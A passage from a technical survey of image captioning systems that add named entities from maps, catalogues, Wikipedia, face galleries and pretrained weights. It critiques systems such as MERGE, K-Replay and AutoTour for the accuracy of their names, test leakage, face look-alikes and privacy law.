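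Another caption says Milngavie station is now part of Abellio ScotRail, but Abellio stopped running Scotland's trains in 2022. An editor can fix this kind of outdated fact in the knowledge base.

### Places that nobody has written about

Every photograph in the dataset had a caption with at least one encyclopaedic fact about a place. This was a sensible way to collect training examples, but the test did not cover the ordinary farm tracks, houses and fields that make up much of Geograph. The 86% applies only to photographs of places likely to have a DBpedia entry.

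Nobody tested what the system does when there is no entry. Ideally, it would name the place and stop. The relation indicator should encourage this, since it makes phrases like "built in" less likely when no date is available. But the version with place names and no facts still wrote dates, and only 6.56% of its facts were right. That version had no relation indicator, so the full system would probably do better, though perhaps not well.

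The system could also choose the wrong subject if it lacks facts about the right one. Suppose someone photographs a cottage next to a famous castle. The system has no facts about the cottage but many about the castle, which is within 1 kilometre, and it treats having many facts as a sign of prominence. It also doesn't know which way the camera was pointing. The picture should help, since a cottage doesn't look much like a castle, but every version tested used the picture, so it isn't clear how much the system relies on it.

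Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTour*, use the camera's direction. Their phone app is a tour guide that labels the buildings in a photograph and describes them. It needs no training of its own:

1. The app fetches the surrounding features from OpenStreetMap. It discards those outside the camera's field of view and those that nearer objects probably hide.
2. A multimodal language model lists the main buildings and natural features in the photograph, and estimates the type, distance and direction of each.
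3. Software matches the two lists, mainly by distance and direction.
4. A language model writes a description of the matched features.

Looking up a photo's location is a better way to identify a minor building than asking a model to recognise it, because the building only has to be on the map. In one area that Xu and colleagues examined, OpenStreetMap had 451 points and 59 larger features, while Google's equivalent service returned about six places, mostly shops and restaurants.

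However, a map entry is often just a name and a type. The app also records what a building contains and what is near it, but not who designed it or when. If the description gives a date, it may well come from the language model's training data. Volunteers rated the results for 125 photographs from China and the United States at 3.6 out of 4 on average. This suggests people liked them, but the ratings don't measure how many statements were true.

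If the location suggests a landmark's name, a large model can check it against the picture. *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model the name of the expected landmark and has it check whether the picture shows it. The model may write a caption only if it finds a match. Otherwise it must state that the picture doesn't match and suggest another landmark if it can. Other systems correct landmark names after writing the caption.

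### Paintings without an article of their own

*Explain Me the Painting* (Bai, Nakashima and Garcia, 2021) takes only the image of a painting as input, although a museum could normally identify the work, which would probably make finding facts easier. One network predicts the artist, period, school and type of painting, and another detects objects. The system uses these predictions and object labels to search about five million Wikipedia articles and keeps the best five. A decoder writes sentences about the painting's content, form and historical context, with slots for names and dates. A language model then fills the slots with names from the articles and the predicted attributes.

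The search almost never found an article about the painting itself. Bai and colleagues checked 150 paintings by hand, and 80.7% had no Wikipedia article of their own. For the other 29, the right article was among the top five results for only one painting (3.4%). Articles about the artist were easier to find, reaching the top five in 36.7% of the cases where one existed. These articles can supply true facts about a painter's life, but they often don't mention the painting.

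People then rated descriptions of 100 paintings for veracity, from 1 to 4, with the title, artist, year and an expert comment in front of them:

| Source of knowledge | Veracity |
|---|---|
| None (*Show, Attend and Tell*) | 1.30 |
| Expert comments found by searching | 1.39 |
| Wikipedia articles found by searching | 1.56 |
| The expert comment on the same painting | 1.72 |

Wikipedia helped a little, but a score of 1.56 is poor on a scale that starts at 1. Even with the correct comment, the score rose only to 1.72, so better searching wouldn't have been enough. Much of the trouble was in the sentences themselves. The system described a river landscape by Abraham van Beyeren as one of the artist's earliest known works. It used the same sentence for *The Hay Wain*, which John Constable painted in his forties, so the sentence would be false whatever name it contained.

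People found the system with Wikipedia more truthful, but it scored only 9.1 on CIDEr, while the captioner without outside knowledge scored 38.6. Bai and colleagues had warned that such scores are a poor way to evaluate art descriptions.

Jiang, Ehinger and Lau (2024), in *KALE*, made identification much easier by giving their captioner the catalogue entry. For most of their tests this included the painting's title, artist, technique, type, school and period. KALE receives the entry as text and also as part of a graph that links some 20,000 paintings to their artists, periods and other details. The graph lets the captioner draw on what paintings have in common, such as the other works of the same artist. Training combines the usual caption loss with one that brings the vectors of a painting and its catalogue entry closer together:

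loss = 0.8 × caption loss + 0.2 × (1 − cosine of image and catalogue vectors)

These are the CIDEr scores on SemArt, a collection of European paintings with expert comments, which other researchers had sorted into different kinds of sentence:

| Sentences | No catalogue data | As text | As text and graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| About what is visible | 21.3 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| About historical background | 13.0 | 20.4 | 21.8 |
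| Sorted by content, form and context | 13.6 | 12.4 | 20.7 |

The catalogue data clearly brought the captions closer to the experts' wording, as one would expect if the captioner could copy the artist's name instead of guessing it. But Jiang and colleagues didn't check whether the captions were true, and some of their examples are worrying. For Rembrandt's painting of Jesus and the woman taken in adultery, KALE's caption described "a virago, stripped to the waist" in the middle of a crowd. Jiang and colleagues prefer this to an earlier system's "group of people", which they say lacks substance. But the woman in the painting is kneeling and dressed, so the vaguer caption is the accurate one.

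KALE also credited *Girl with a Flute* to Pieter de Hooch, when the expected answer was Vermeer. The museum that owns the painting has since attributed it to an associate of Vermeer, so the reference is also out of date, but de Hooch is wrong either way. One of the four test collections provided only titles, and if this painting came from it, the captioner had to guess the artist.

More recent systems combine art databases with large models. *ArtRAG* (2025) describes one that retrieves structured information about artists, styles and periods, and compares its explanations with those of GPT-4o. In one example, GPT-4o, without this information, gave an interpretation unrelated to the painting. However, models can infer too much from information about a period. Asked how a painting reflected the artist's personal beliefs, a model cited the gold background as a sign of the artist's faith. Gold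 backgrounds were standard in medieval religious art, so they reveal very little about what one painter believed.

*ArtSeek* (2025) includes a human study that compares a system with retrieval to a much larger model without access to outside sources. Both must name the subject, the figures and the period, and cite up to three works or artists as evidence. Asking for evidence is useful because readers can check it. But the instructions require both to give their most likely answer and never decline, so neither can get credit for leaving a doubtful painting unnamed. The models may mark doubtful points as uncertain, which partly makes up for this.

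*Conducting Stylistic Analysis of Paintings through an Art-History Agent* (2026) resolves conflicts between sources differently. When the model revises its description, it keeps visual features as the main evidence and uses catalogue data only to support or limit what it writes. This makes sense for a study of style, but for the artist and date, the catalogue should normally come first because it is far more reliable than a guess from the brushwork.

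### Captions for Wikipedia's own pictures

Each picture on Wikipedia has a description on Wikimedia Commons, the site that stores it, and appears in a particular section of an article. In *Show, Interpret and Tell*, Nguyen, Biten and colleagues (2022) used about 2.6 million examples to train captioning models that combine the picture, the description and the section. The right caption depends on the article, since the same view of a Swiss town can illustrate a page about the town or one about banking.

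They added a training task in which software hides most of the names of people, organisations, cities and countries in a caption, and the model has to restore them from the picture and the text. For the strongest captioner, based on the language model T5, this raised entity recall from 33.7% to 35.7% but lowered precision from 40.7% to 39.7%. Two other captioners improved slightly on both measures.

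The picture made little difference to T5. With the extra training task, CIDEr was 278.7 without the picture and 279.1 with it. Adding the picture lowered precision by about one point and raised recall by 1.5 points. The *Transform and Tell* captioner did benefit from the picture, which raised its recall from 27.1% to 34.6% at the same precision.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the captioners had learned to copy from the text supplied to them. They called a test picture easy if more than half of its human caption overlapped with that text, and hard otherwise. T5's entity precision was 43.9% on the easy pictures and 22.6% on the hard ones. For the hard pictures, human captions had an average overlap of 0.35 with the text, while T5's had 0.79.

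Copying is safe when the description already says what the picture shows, but riskier when a caption mixes the description with a section about something else. One photograph shows an unidentified soldier on the Eastern Front from the Blue Division, a unit of Spanish volunteers who fought for Germany. The accompanying section is about Nurnberg, a German plan to defend the Pyrenees. One captioner placed the soldier in the Pyrenees, and another used the name of the plan as his surname, calling him "Luis Nurnberg". Both texts were accurate and came with the picture, so the errors were not caused by a failed search.

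The captioners also kept using names from the text when Nguyen and colleagues paired sections with pictures from elsewhere to test whether the captions would change. For a park in Lisbon, they repeatedly produced "Aerial view of Bela Vista Park" for different pictures. Nguyen and colleagues treat this mainly as a lack of variety, but it also matters for accuracy to a reader, because a caption can name the park correctly from the text while the picture shows somewhere else.

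## Databases that pair names with pictures, from 2021

When a photograph has no coordinates, article or catalogue entry, a captioner can identify the subject by comparing the photograph with pictures whose subjects are already named. Researchers call a collection of such pictures a gallery. In 2016, before captioners used galleries, *MS-Celeb-1m* proposed a test in which software recognises a million celebrities from their faces and links each one to an entry in a knowledge base. It listed image captioning among the uses.

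A 2021 system, which You and colleagues credit to Zhao and Wu, brought the idea to news captioning. Zhao and Wu published a journal version in 2024. The system's knowledge base consists of Wikipedia entries and their pictures. It builds one graph from the names and relations in the article and another from the objects in the photograph. A matching module, trained on the Wikipedia pairs, links the two graphs so a face in the photograph can be matched to a name in the article. The decoder then attends to the combined graph.

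The entity F1 on GoodNews was 23.39, compared with 23.33 for NewsMEP, a 2022 captioner that combined CLIP with a language model. This small difference is little evidence that the pictures helped much.

### EVCap's memory of everyday objects

*EVCap* (Li, Vo and colleagues, 2023) uses a much smaller store of ordinary objects. It holds 14,596 pictures of 1,203 kinds of object, with up to ten photographs and five AI-generated pictures of each. EVCap compares images with these pictures, whereas Vo's earlier dictionary-based captioner compared image regions with definitions. For a new product, pictures are easier to find than a good definition.

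EVCap captions a photograph as follows:

1. An image encoder turns the photograph into 32 vectors, which can capture different things in the scene.
2. For each vector, the software finds the stored picture with the highest cosine and takes its name.
3. It removes duplicate names and keeps the ten with the best matches.
4. A fusion module compares these names with the image features and produces vectors that should favour the relevant names.
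5. The language model Vicuna-13B writes the caption from these vectors and the image features.

The fusion module has to filter out many irrelevant names. For a photograph of a hamster, the ten names were pillow, hamster, grizzly, gameboard, kitten, spectacles, cat, blanket, giraffe and pug-dog. EVCap generated the correct caption, "A small hamster sitting on a blanket next to a hand". Versions without the memory generated captions that described the hamster as being on a couch or a bed.

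Adding the memory and the fusion module raised CIDEr from 109.0 to 119.3 on nocaps and from 134.1 to 140.1 on COCO. Li and colleagues also trained versions that retrieved different numbers of names, and the one that retrieved none did worst on nocaps, so the names seem to help. However, deleting 90% of the memory lowered the nocaps score by only one point, so a few roughly suitable names are apparently enough.

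Anyone can extend EVCap's memory without retraining the captioner. Li and colleagues tried this on WHOOPS, a collection of 500 generated pictures that defy common sense, such as a blue Pikachu. EVCap first called the Pikachu a "blue and yellow cartoon character". After they added 2,396 objects from WHOOPS to the memory, it correctly wrote "A blue Pikachu is sitting on the floor." This was an easy test, because the new names came from the same collection used for testing. Even so, the CIDEr score rose only from 85.3 to 86.3. Li and colleagues don't report how often the captions named objects that weren't in the pictures.

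### How MERGE names a face

MERGE, from You and colleagues, has entries for about 489,000 specific people, places and things, with 2.2 million pictures. Most of the names come from the GoodNews and NYTimes800k datasets, and the rest from four existing collections of celebrity faces. For each name from the news datasets, software collects a picture from Wikipedia and up to five from Google. It also collects background text from Wikipedia and IMDb, a film database, and a language model turns this text into a small graph. The entry for Apple's translation software Rosetta, for example, contains the triple (Rosetta, named after, Rosetta Stone).

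To caption a photograph, MERGE first condenses the article:

1. A multimodal language model reads the photograph and the article and drafts a caption of at most 30 words.
2. It uses the draft to select up to five relevant sentences.
3. It summarises the whole article in about 100 words, so that the selection doesn't lose the wider story.

It then consults the store:

4. A face detector finds the faces in the photograph, and a recognition network turns each one into a vector y. The software compares y with the vector xⱼ of every stored face and takes the name that belongs to the closest: j* = argmaxⱼ cos(xⱼ, y).
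5. If the photograph has no faces, CLIP turns the whole picture into a vector, and the software looks for the most similar stored pictures in the same way.
6. Other software finds the names in the selected sentences, and a language model works out how they are related. This gives a base graph.
7. The system fetches the stored graph for each of these names, merges them all into the base graph and removes duplicates.

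Finally, InstructBLIP, which EAMA also uses, generates the caption from the photograph, the draft, the sentences, the summary, the matched names and the merged graph.

The face search always returns a name. You and colleagues mention a minimum confidence for detecting a face, but no minimum similarity for identifying it. The search therefore gives a passer-by who isn't in the database the name of the stored person who looks most like them, and the captioner has to use the article to rule out that name.

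The graph starts from the names in the text, so if the face search identifies someone the article never mentions, the captioner gets a name but no background facts. The relations can also be wrong. You and colleagues illustrate the sixth step with a report on a baseball game between the Detroit Tigers and the Kansas City Royals. The relations the model extracted include (Tigers, member of, CBS Corporation), which would make the team part of a broadcaster.

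### Which parts of MERGE improve the names

You and colleagues compared MERGE with InstructBLIP fine-tuned on the same captions, and tested the picture matching and the background graph separately. The table gives entity precision, recall and F1. The last column is an estimate of how many names in the generated captions fail to match for every 100 names in the journalists' captions. It follows from precision P and recall R:

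unmatched names = R × (1 − P) / P

| Dataset | Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unmatched names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoodNews | Fine-tuned only | 32.23 | 27.64 | 29.76 | 58 |
| GoodNews | With picture matching | 33.72 | 30.98 | 32.29 | 61 |
| GoodNews | With background graph | 28.91 | 30.94 | 29.89 | 76 |
| GoodNews | Full MERGE | 32.89 | 31.93 | 32.40 | 65 |
| NYTimes800k | Fine-tuned only | 28.72 | 29.69 | 29.20 | 74 |
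| NYTimes800k | With picture matching | 30.53 | 34.82 | 32.53 | 79 |
| NYTimes800k | With background graph | 27.80 | 32.59 | 30.01 | 85 |
| NYTimes800k | Full MERGE | 31.87 | 36.04 | 33.83 | 77 |
| Visual News | Fine-tuned only | 26.20 | 28.04 | 27.09 | 79 |
| Visual News | With picture matching | 29.74 | 25.17 | 27.26 | 59 |
| Visual News | With background graph | 27.06 | 28.99 | 27.99 | 78 |
| Visual News | Full MERGE | 29.88 | 29.45 | 29.66 | 69 |

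On GoodNews, picture matching raised F1 by 2.53 points, nearly all of the full system's 2.64-point gain. Most of this gain came from recall, which rose by 4.29 points, while precision rose by 0.66. For every 100 names that journalists used, MERGE got about four more right than the fine-tuned model, but also wrote about seven more that the journalists hadn't used. Some of those will be true, as with EAMA's extra names, but the result doesn't show that MERGE makes fewer false statements.

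The background graph did worse than picture matching. By itself it raised recall by about as much, but precision fell by more than three points and the number of unmatched names rose from 58 to 76. The graph includes many people and organisations connected with those in the article, and most of them aren't in the photograph. The captioner seems to have used some of these names just because they were in its input.

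MERGE did better on NYTimes800k, where precision rose by 3.15 points and recall by 6.35, so it added about six matching names and only three unmatched ones. Picture matching was again the most useful part, but condensing the article by itself also raised F1 from 29.20 to 31.01.

On Visual News, which comes from four other news organisations, picture matching alone improved F1 by just 0.17, because precision rose but recall fell. The full MERGE system produced about ten fewer unmatched names than the fine-tuned model and one more matching name. Visual News is the only one of the three datasets on which MERGE reduced the number of unmatched names.

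It isn't clear why. Combining picture matching with the graph brought precision on Visual News back down to 26.36, and adding the condensed article raised it to 29.88. These changes are hard to explain from the intended role of each part. You et al. list a single random seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The 0.11-point difference on GoodNews between picture matching alone and full MERGE certainly could be.

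MERGE is better at naming people than places or organisations. On GoodNews, its F1 was 45.3 for people, 33.2 for countries, cities and states, and 28.3 for organisations. Of the people's names it wrote, 48.2% matched the journalist's, compared with 31.0% for Qu, Tuytelaars and Moens's captioner, which matches faces with names without a gallery. MERGE's main addition, a face search, may explain its strength on people, but You and colleagues don't break down the fine-tuned model's score by type of name.

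### Were the test names in the store?

You et al. took their list of entities from "the GoodNews and NYTimes800k datasets". They don't say whether they used only the training articles or also the test articles and captions. If they used both, the database was built partly around the people the system would be tested on.

This would make the gallery's coverage unrealistically good, although it wouldn't reveal any particular answer, because MERGE still has to pick one name out of hundreds of thousands. Almost everyone in the test photographs would already have an entry, whereas a newspaper's next photograph may show someone who has never been in the news. The effect would be largest for people named in a test caption but not in its article, which is where the gallery is most useful. It would hardly matter for famous people, because any reasonable list would include them. One example is Clint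 Eastwood, whom MERGE recognised in a film still although the article didn't mention him.

The pictures could be a bigger problem than the names. To avoid overlap, You and colleagues removed stored pictures whose CLIP vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a training picture, but they don't describe a similar check against the test pictures. A Google search for someone in a *New York Times* story could easily return the photograph that ran with it. If that photograph is also a test picture, MERGE only has to find the same face in the same photograph, which is far easier than recognising the person at another event.

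Visual News offers a partial check for leakage, because You and colleagues kept it out of the store. Picture matching added 2.53 and 3.33 points of F1 on the two datasets that supplied names to the store, and 0.17 on Visual News. Leakage would produce this gap, but so would a store that lacks many of the people in Visual News, which is a real limit of galleries. Rebuilding the store from the training articles alone, filtering it against the test pictures and repeating the test would separate the two explanations. Until someone does this, the Visual News result is the safer guide to how much the gallery helps with new material.

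### The right names in the wrong places

The face search produces a set of names, but the published description includes no step that matches each name to a face for the captioner. This matters when a caption gives people's positions. For one picture, the journalist wrote "From left, Alyssa Milano, Anita Hill and Monica Lewinsky." MERGE generated "From left, Anita Hill, Monica Lewinsky and Alyssa Milano," which puts all three names in the wrong position. The reference caption for another picture lists Jacquemus, Salvatore Ferragamo and Stella McCartney from left to right, and MERGE swapped the first two.

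You et al. present both captions as successes, and both score well on entity F1 because every name matches. The software already has the position of each face when it looks up the name, so passing the name and position to the captioner should be a fairly simple improvement.

The Eastwood caption has a different problem, a wrong date. For a still from *The Bridges of Madison County*, MERGE correctly named Eastwood and his co-star, Meryl Streep, but placed them on the film set in 1995. The film was shot in 1994 and released in 1995. The journalist described a scene from the film and gave 1995 as the film's year. The gallery correctly supplied an actor whom the article didn't name, but the decoder gave the release year as the year of the shoot. The caption is still a clear improvement on the one from *Transform and Tell*, whose captioner identified the pair as the novel's author, Robert James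 Waller, and his daughter.

### Look-alikes and strangers

Sun, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Named Entity Linking*, tested identification separately from captioning. They had software link each face in about 48,000 news photographs to one of some 120,000 people on Wikipedia. Annotators had used the original captions to help determine the correct answers.

When the software compared faces only, its first guess was right for 31.0% of the test faces, or 42.1% after training on similar photographs. In one case it mistook Bill Clinton for Andy Gill, who looks very much like him. A version of CLIP that compared the photograph with each person's name and short description was right 59.5% of the time. It could use clues such as a golf course or a lectern, but it tended to confuse one golfer with another. Using the descriptions to produce a shortlist and the faces to reorder it raised accuracy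 to 73.7%.

These percentages don't apply directly to MERGE, which has a newer recognition network and several pictures of most people. How the two methods complement each other is more informative. They chose the same person for only 30.1% of the faces, even though each was right more often than that. A captioning system that gave a name only when both methods agreed would leave most people unnamed, but the names it did give would probably be much more reliable.

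A bigger gallery makes look-alikes more common. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes research on galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, in which the share of correct first guesses fell roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the gallery's size:

accuracy ≈ a − b × log₁₀(number of people)

Each tenfold increase in the gallery therefore lowers identification accuracy by about b percentage points. The best match among the other people becomes more similar to the photograph, while the similarity of the right person's stored pictures stays the same. MERGE's store contains about 400,000 people, far more than these tests covered. Adding people still makes sense if many subjects are missing, but each addition makes the others slightly harder to identify.

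Sun and colleagues also left out anyone without a Wikipedia entry, so the gallery always included the right person. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) points out that most academic research assumes this, although real searches can't rely on it. It mentions concern over false arrests in police work, where the top match may not be the person in the photograph. A wrong name in a news caption could also do serious harm, for example if the picture shows a suspect.

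As a safeguard, the software usually names the closest match only if its similarity reaches a threshold, and otherwise treats the person as unknown. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) reports that this approach is brittle because the best threshold depends on the recognition software, the people and the conditions, so each new use needs its own. It also finds that consensus about the top-ranked identity predicts whether someone is in the gallery more accurately than a threshold does.

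Any such rule reduces the number of wrong names but leaves more people unnamed. *Watchlist Challenge* (2024) describes a contest in which systems had to find listed people in photographs that also showed strangers. The best system recognised 92% of the listed people at the most lenient setting. Two others recognised 86% to 88% when the rules allowed an average of one false identification per picture. That error rate might be tolerable if a guard checks every alert, but it would be far too high for published captions. A useful captioning test would measure how many people a system names correctly when it is allowed to misname, say, one in a hundred. You et al. don't report such a measurement for MERGE.

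Comparing the photograph only with people named in the article would avoid most look-alikes, because it would shrink the gallery from hundreds of thousands of people to perhaps a dozen. But such a captioner could not have named Eastwood. A captioner could instead search the article's names first, then accept a match from the full gallery only if it is very close. This seems a sensible compromise, although MERGE doesn't work this way.

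### Missing, old and mislabelled pictures

Pictures can't identify everything a caption names. Dates have no appearance, and an organisation may be recognisable only by a logo in the shot. Many people and places also have no usable picture online. You and colleagues found that distinct pictures are scarce for lesser-known entities, so a picture database is weakest for the people a large model is also least likely to recognise.

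Old pictures make matching harder. Sun and colleagues kept only one picture of each person, and they suggest that many of these were too old to resemble the person in the news. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, tests commercial face recognition software and likewise reports that it misses more matches as the time between two photographs grows. Storing several pictures from different years should help. MERGE allows for this by keeping up to five pictures from Google, but its procedure does not favour recent ones.

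MERGE updates the gallery automatically. When a new name appears in the news, software collects pictures and background text and removes near-duplicates. You et al. don't describe a check that the pictures show the right person. A search for an unfamiliar name may return a namesake, or a group photograph in which someone else is more prominent. One mislabelled face could then produce the same false caption repeatedly, but an editor who notices the error can delete the picture.

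*SAKE* (2026) describes a system that avoids some of this work by searching the web when needed. The system identifies names in a text and finds the matching people or things in the accompanying picture. It doesn't write captions, but its method would suit a captioner. The model looks for distinctive features in the search results, such as a logo's red triangle or a person's grey hair, and then looks for the same features in the original picture. If it doesn't find them, it must report that the entity isn't visible. This lets it reject a bad match, which MERGE's face search has no way to do. Live searches are more current than a stored gallery, but they can return mislabelled pictures too.

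### Legal and company limits on naming faces

A gallery of faces, unlike one of bridges, contains personal data. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, data that software uses to identify someone by their face belongs to a special category, which organisations may process only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. Countries can make exceptions for journalism, and these vary from country to country.

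Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet. It isn't obvious how the ban would apply to a commercial version of MERGE. Its software searches for particular names, which sounds targeted, but there are hundreds of thousands of them, and the update procedure adds people simply because an article mentions them. The Act exempts systems that exist only for scientific research, so a newspaper couldn't assume it may do what the researchers did.

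The United States has no general federal law of this kind, and rules vary by state. One of the strictest is Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law, which requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry and lets individuals sue. The consent requirement would be hard to meet for a news archive with pictures of thousands of private citizens.

Companies have added their own restrictions. OpenAI trained GPT-4V, released in 2023, to refuse to identify people from their pictures, and Anthropic's documentation has ruled out using Claude to name people in images. Under policies like these, a captioner can still use a name from an article or a visible name tag, but developers can't rely on the model itself to recognise a face. MERGE matches faces in separate software and gives the captioner the name as text, but a developer who did this with a commercial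 model would still have to check the provider's terms.

Landmarks, artworks and products raise few of these problems. MERGE's store includes about 84,000 places, organisations, works and products from the news datasets, with some 472,000 pictures. The MERGE paper doesn't report separately how much these pictures improve captions. MERGE also doesn't search them when a photograph contains a face, even if the person is standing in front of the Eiffel Tower.

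## Knowledge held in the model's weights, from 2023

MERGE depends on 2.2 million stored pictures that someone has to keep correct. Cheng and colleagues argue that captioners can do without a database, because the web images used in pretraining already show the Eiffel Tower from many angles, often with text that names it. A retrieval system can name only what its store contains, and it usually needs specially written captions for training. A pretrained model avoids both limits, but it still has to be made to use the names it has learned.

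There is a good case for relying on knowledge in the model's weights. Without retrieval, OFA included a correct keyword in 43.8% of its captions. Models can also use their weights to identify what an image shows, a step where retrieval systems often fail. Developers now deliberately train models to do this. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model from Alibaba, describes a large set of pretraining data built around particular animals, landmarks, foods and products.

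### How K-Replay works

COCO's captions almost never contain names, and training OFA on them lowered its score to 34.0%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old abilities while learning a new task. Their remedy, K-Replay, mixes 5,000 pictures from the pretraining data into the training. Software selects pictures whose accompanying text contains one of 120 keywords. The rest of that text is too unreliable to serve as a caption, so the model writes its own caption for each picture, and three extra terms in the loss then correct it.

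The first term rewards the model for including the keyword. For each piece wᵢ of the keyword, the software adds up the probabilities that the decoder gave it at every step of the sentence:

sᵢ = Σₜ p(wᵢ at step t)

coverage loss = −Σᵢ log σ(sᵢ)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The coverage loss falls as sᵢ rises, wherever in the sentence the keyword appears. By itself, it would favour a caption that repeated "Eiffel Tower" again and again, so there is also a repetition penalty:

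repetition penalty = Σᵢ (1 − sᵢ)²

The two terms add up to 1.69 for a piece of a keyword that the decoder is certain to leave out, 0.31 for one it is certain to write once, and 1.13 for one it is certain to write twice. A lower total is better, so the model does best by using the name about once.

The third term is meant to restrain hallucination. Cheng and colleagues use a second copy of the model that has had only ordinary training on COCO. Its captions are generic but contain few invented details. K-Replay penalises the new model when its word probabilities differ from this copy's, a technique called distillation. The full loss is:

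loss = caption loss on COCO + λ₁ × (coverage loss + repetition penalty) + λ₂ × distillation loss

For OFA, λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1. The coverage and distillation losses partly conflict, because the generic copy would tend to write "tower" where the keyword is "Eiffel Tower". Ideally, the caption includes the name but is otherwise as cautious as the generic copy's caption.

The evidence that distillation reduces hallucination is indirect. K-Replay's captions had lower word-overlap scores without distillation, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign of more hallucination, but clumsier wording would also lower the scores.

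### Famous subjects only

Cheng and colleagues built the KnowCap test set by asking ChatGPT for well-known subjects and keeping 240: 89 landmarks, 71 brands, 35 foods and 45 film characters. They then gathered more than 20,000 pictures from the web, and annotators chose 1,424 of them. Over 96% of the keywords occur more than 50 times in Conceptual 12M, a common source of pretraining data, so KnowCap is suitable for testing whether a captioner uses names it has had a chance to learn. It is of little use for testing knowledge of obscure subjects such as Kelso Bridge.

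The table shows recognition accuracy, in percent. The last column covers 120 categories that were absent from the replay pictures.

| Model | Before caption training | Ordinary caption training | K-Replay | K-Replay, categories not replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | 43.8 | 34.0 | 54.5 | 52.9 |
| BLIP | 32.7 | 21.9 | 50.3 | 47.9 |
| GIT | 34.6 | 55.6 | 68.0 | 68.8 |

The last column is the best evidence for the rival view, because K-Replay had not covered these names. However, nearly all of them are common in pretraining data, so they weren't new to the models. K-Replay also beat ordinary training when it used only one picture for each of the 120 keywords. So few pictures could hardly teach a model what dozens of landmarks look like, which means the model must have learned most of this earlier.

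The way the model is reminded affects its score. When Cheng and colleagues trained OFA on the replay pictures' original web text instead of the keyword task, it scored only 33.6%. Four standard methods of preventing forgetting scored between 30.4% and 37.2%.

### Right names counted, wrong names not

A wrong name lowers recognition accuracy no more than a missing one. On KnowCap's 1,000 test pictures, K-Replay raised the number of OFA captions with a correct keyword from 340 to 545. If the other 660 captions were all vague before K-Replay, and 150 of the remaining 455 contained a wrong name after it, K-Replay would have added 205 correct names and 150 false ones, and its score would still be 54.5%. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many names were wrong.

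K-Replay selects its pictures by checking only the accompanying text, so a keyword may refer to something that isn't visible, and the coverage loss still rewards the model for writing it. The replay pictures also never teach the model to leave a landmark unnamed when the identification is uncertain.

OFA's CIDEr score on COCO fell only slightly, from 139.3 with ordinary training to 138.1 with K-Replay. The score would probably have fallen further if the model had added false names to ordinary photographs, because the human captions its output is compared with contain almost no names.

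*Beam-Guided Knowledge Replay for Knowledge-Rich Image Captioning using Vision-Language Model* describes KRCapVLM, an extension of K-Replay. KRCapVLM uses beam search to write the practice captions, adjusts the size of the training steps on a schedule, and adds an attention layer that relates parts of the image to one another. In the paper's own tests, OFA scored 38.5% with ordinary training and 50.4% with K-Replay. Adding the schedule raised the score to 54.2%, and adding beam search raised it to 63.3%, but then adding the attention layer lowered it to 58.9%.

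For categories that weren't replayed, beam search raised recognition accuracy from 55.6% to 57.7%, compared with 45.8% for K-Replay. But it lowered CIDEr from 91.0 to 82.6. More wrong names or less conventional wording could explain the drop.

The published examples include wrong names. K-Replay described someone handling caviar as cutting up a blackberry. It captioned a Scooby-Doo cartoon as "A bear in the big blue house", which is the title of a different children's programme. KRCapVLM's caption about "scooping seeds from a caviar dish" mistakes caviar for seeds, but it counts as correct under recognition accuracy because it contains the keyword.

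K-Replay has since served as a baseline for AKGMA, a captioner that adds a knowledge graph.

### What current models can name

OFA dates from 2022, and later models have learned from far more data. In January 2026, Zhou, Shao and colleagues published *WorldVQA*, a test of 3,500 questions in which a model must name what a picture shows, such as a bird, a landmark or a phone. The pictures contain no text that reveals the answer. Vague answers count as incorrect, so "dog" is marked wrong for a picture of a Bichon Frise.

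The first two columns of numbers below come from their results, and the third is 100% minus the sum of those two. All three leave out questions about people.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect or too vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 52.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 5.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 59.2% |
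| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5% | 0.0% | 76.5% |

These scores understate how well the models would do on an average holiday photograph, because Zhou and colleagues discarded every question that all five of their trial models answered correctly, along with some other easy ones. The last column includes false names and also answers like "flower", which were frequent for plants and animals.

A model can answer more questions correctly and still make more mistakes. GPT-5.2 declined far fewer questions than GPT-5.1. Its share of correct answers was 3.5 percentage points higher, but its share of incorrect or vague answers was also higher, by 7.4 points.

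The scores by subject combine accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 44.7 for places and buildings, 45.1 for nature, 48.1 for products and other objects, and 52.4 for brands. Zhou and colleagues excluded public figures from the overall results because the closed models often refuse to name people. Among open models, Kimi K2.5 scored 50.9 on public figures and Qwen3-VL-235B scored 26.2.

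No model reached 50% overall on WorldVQA in January, but two had passed it by July. Kimi (2026) reported 56.7% for Claude Fable 5, 51.0% for Kimi K3 and 41.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a version of the test that requires an answer. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, also created WorldVQA, so an independent ranking would be useful. Newer models have come out since and may well score higher.

Rare subjects are still harder for models. Zhou and colleagues compared the difficulty of their questions with how common each name is in a large vocabulary drawn from web data, and found that the questions no trial model could answer tended to involve rarer names. Training choices may contribute to this, as *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes sampling prominent entities more heavily than rare ones. This makes sense for a general-purpose model but is less helpful to someone captioning a local archive.

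A model can identify the general category of something in an image and still get its name wrong. *Tanawpamana* (2026), a test on heritage sites in the Philippines, distinguishes recognising a castle from recognising Windsor Castle. *FIKA-Bench* (2026) describes multimodal models as unreliable at making distinctions within a category, and *Ground Then Rank* (2026) cites the difficulty of telling similar entities apart as a reason to add retrieval.

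### Guessing when the name is unknown

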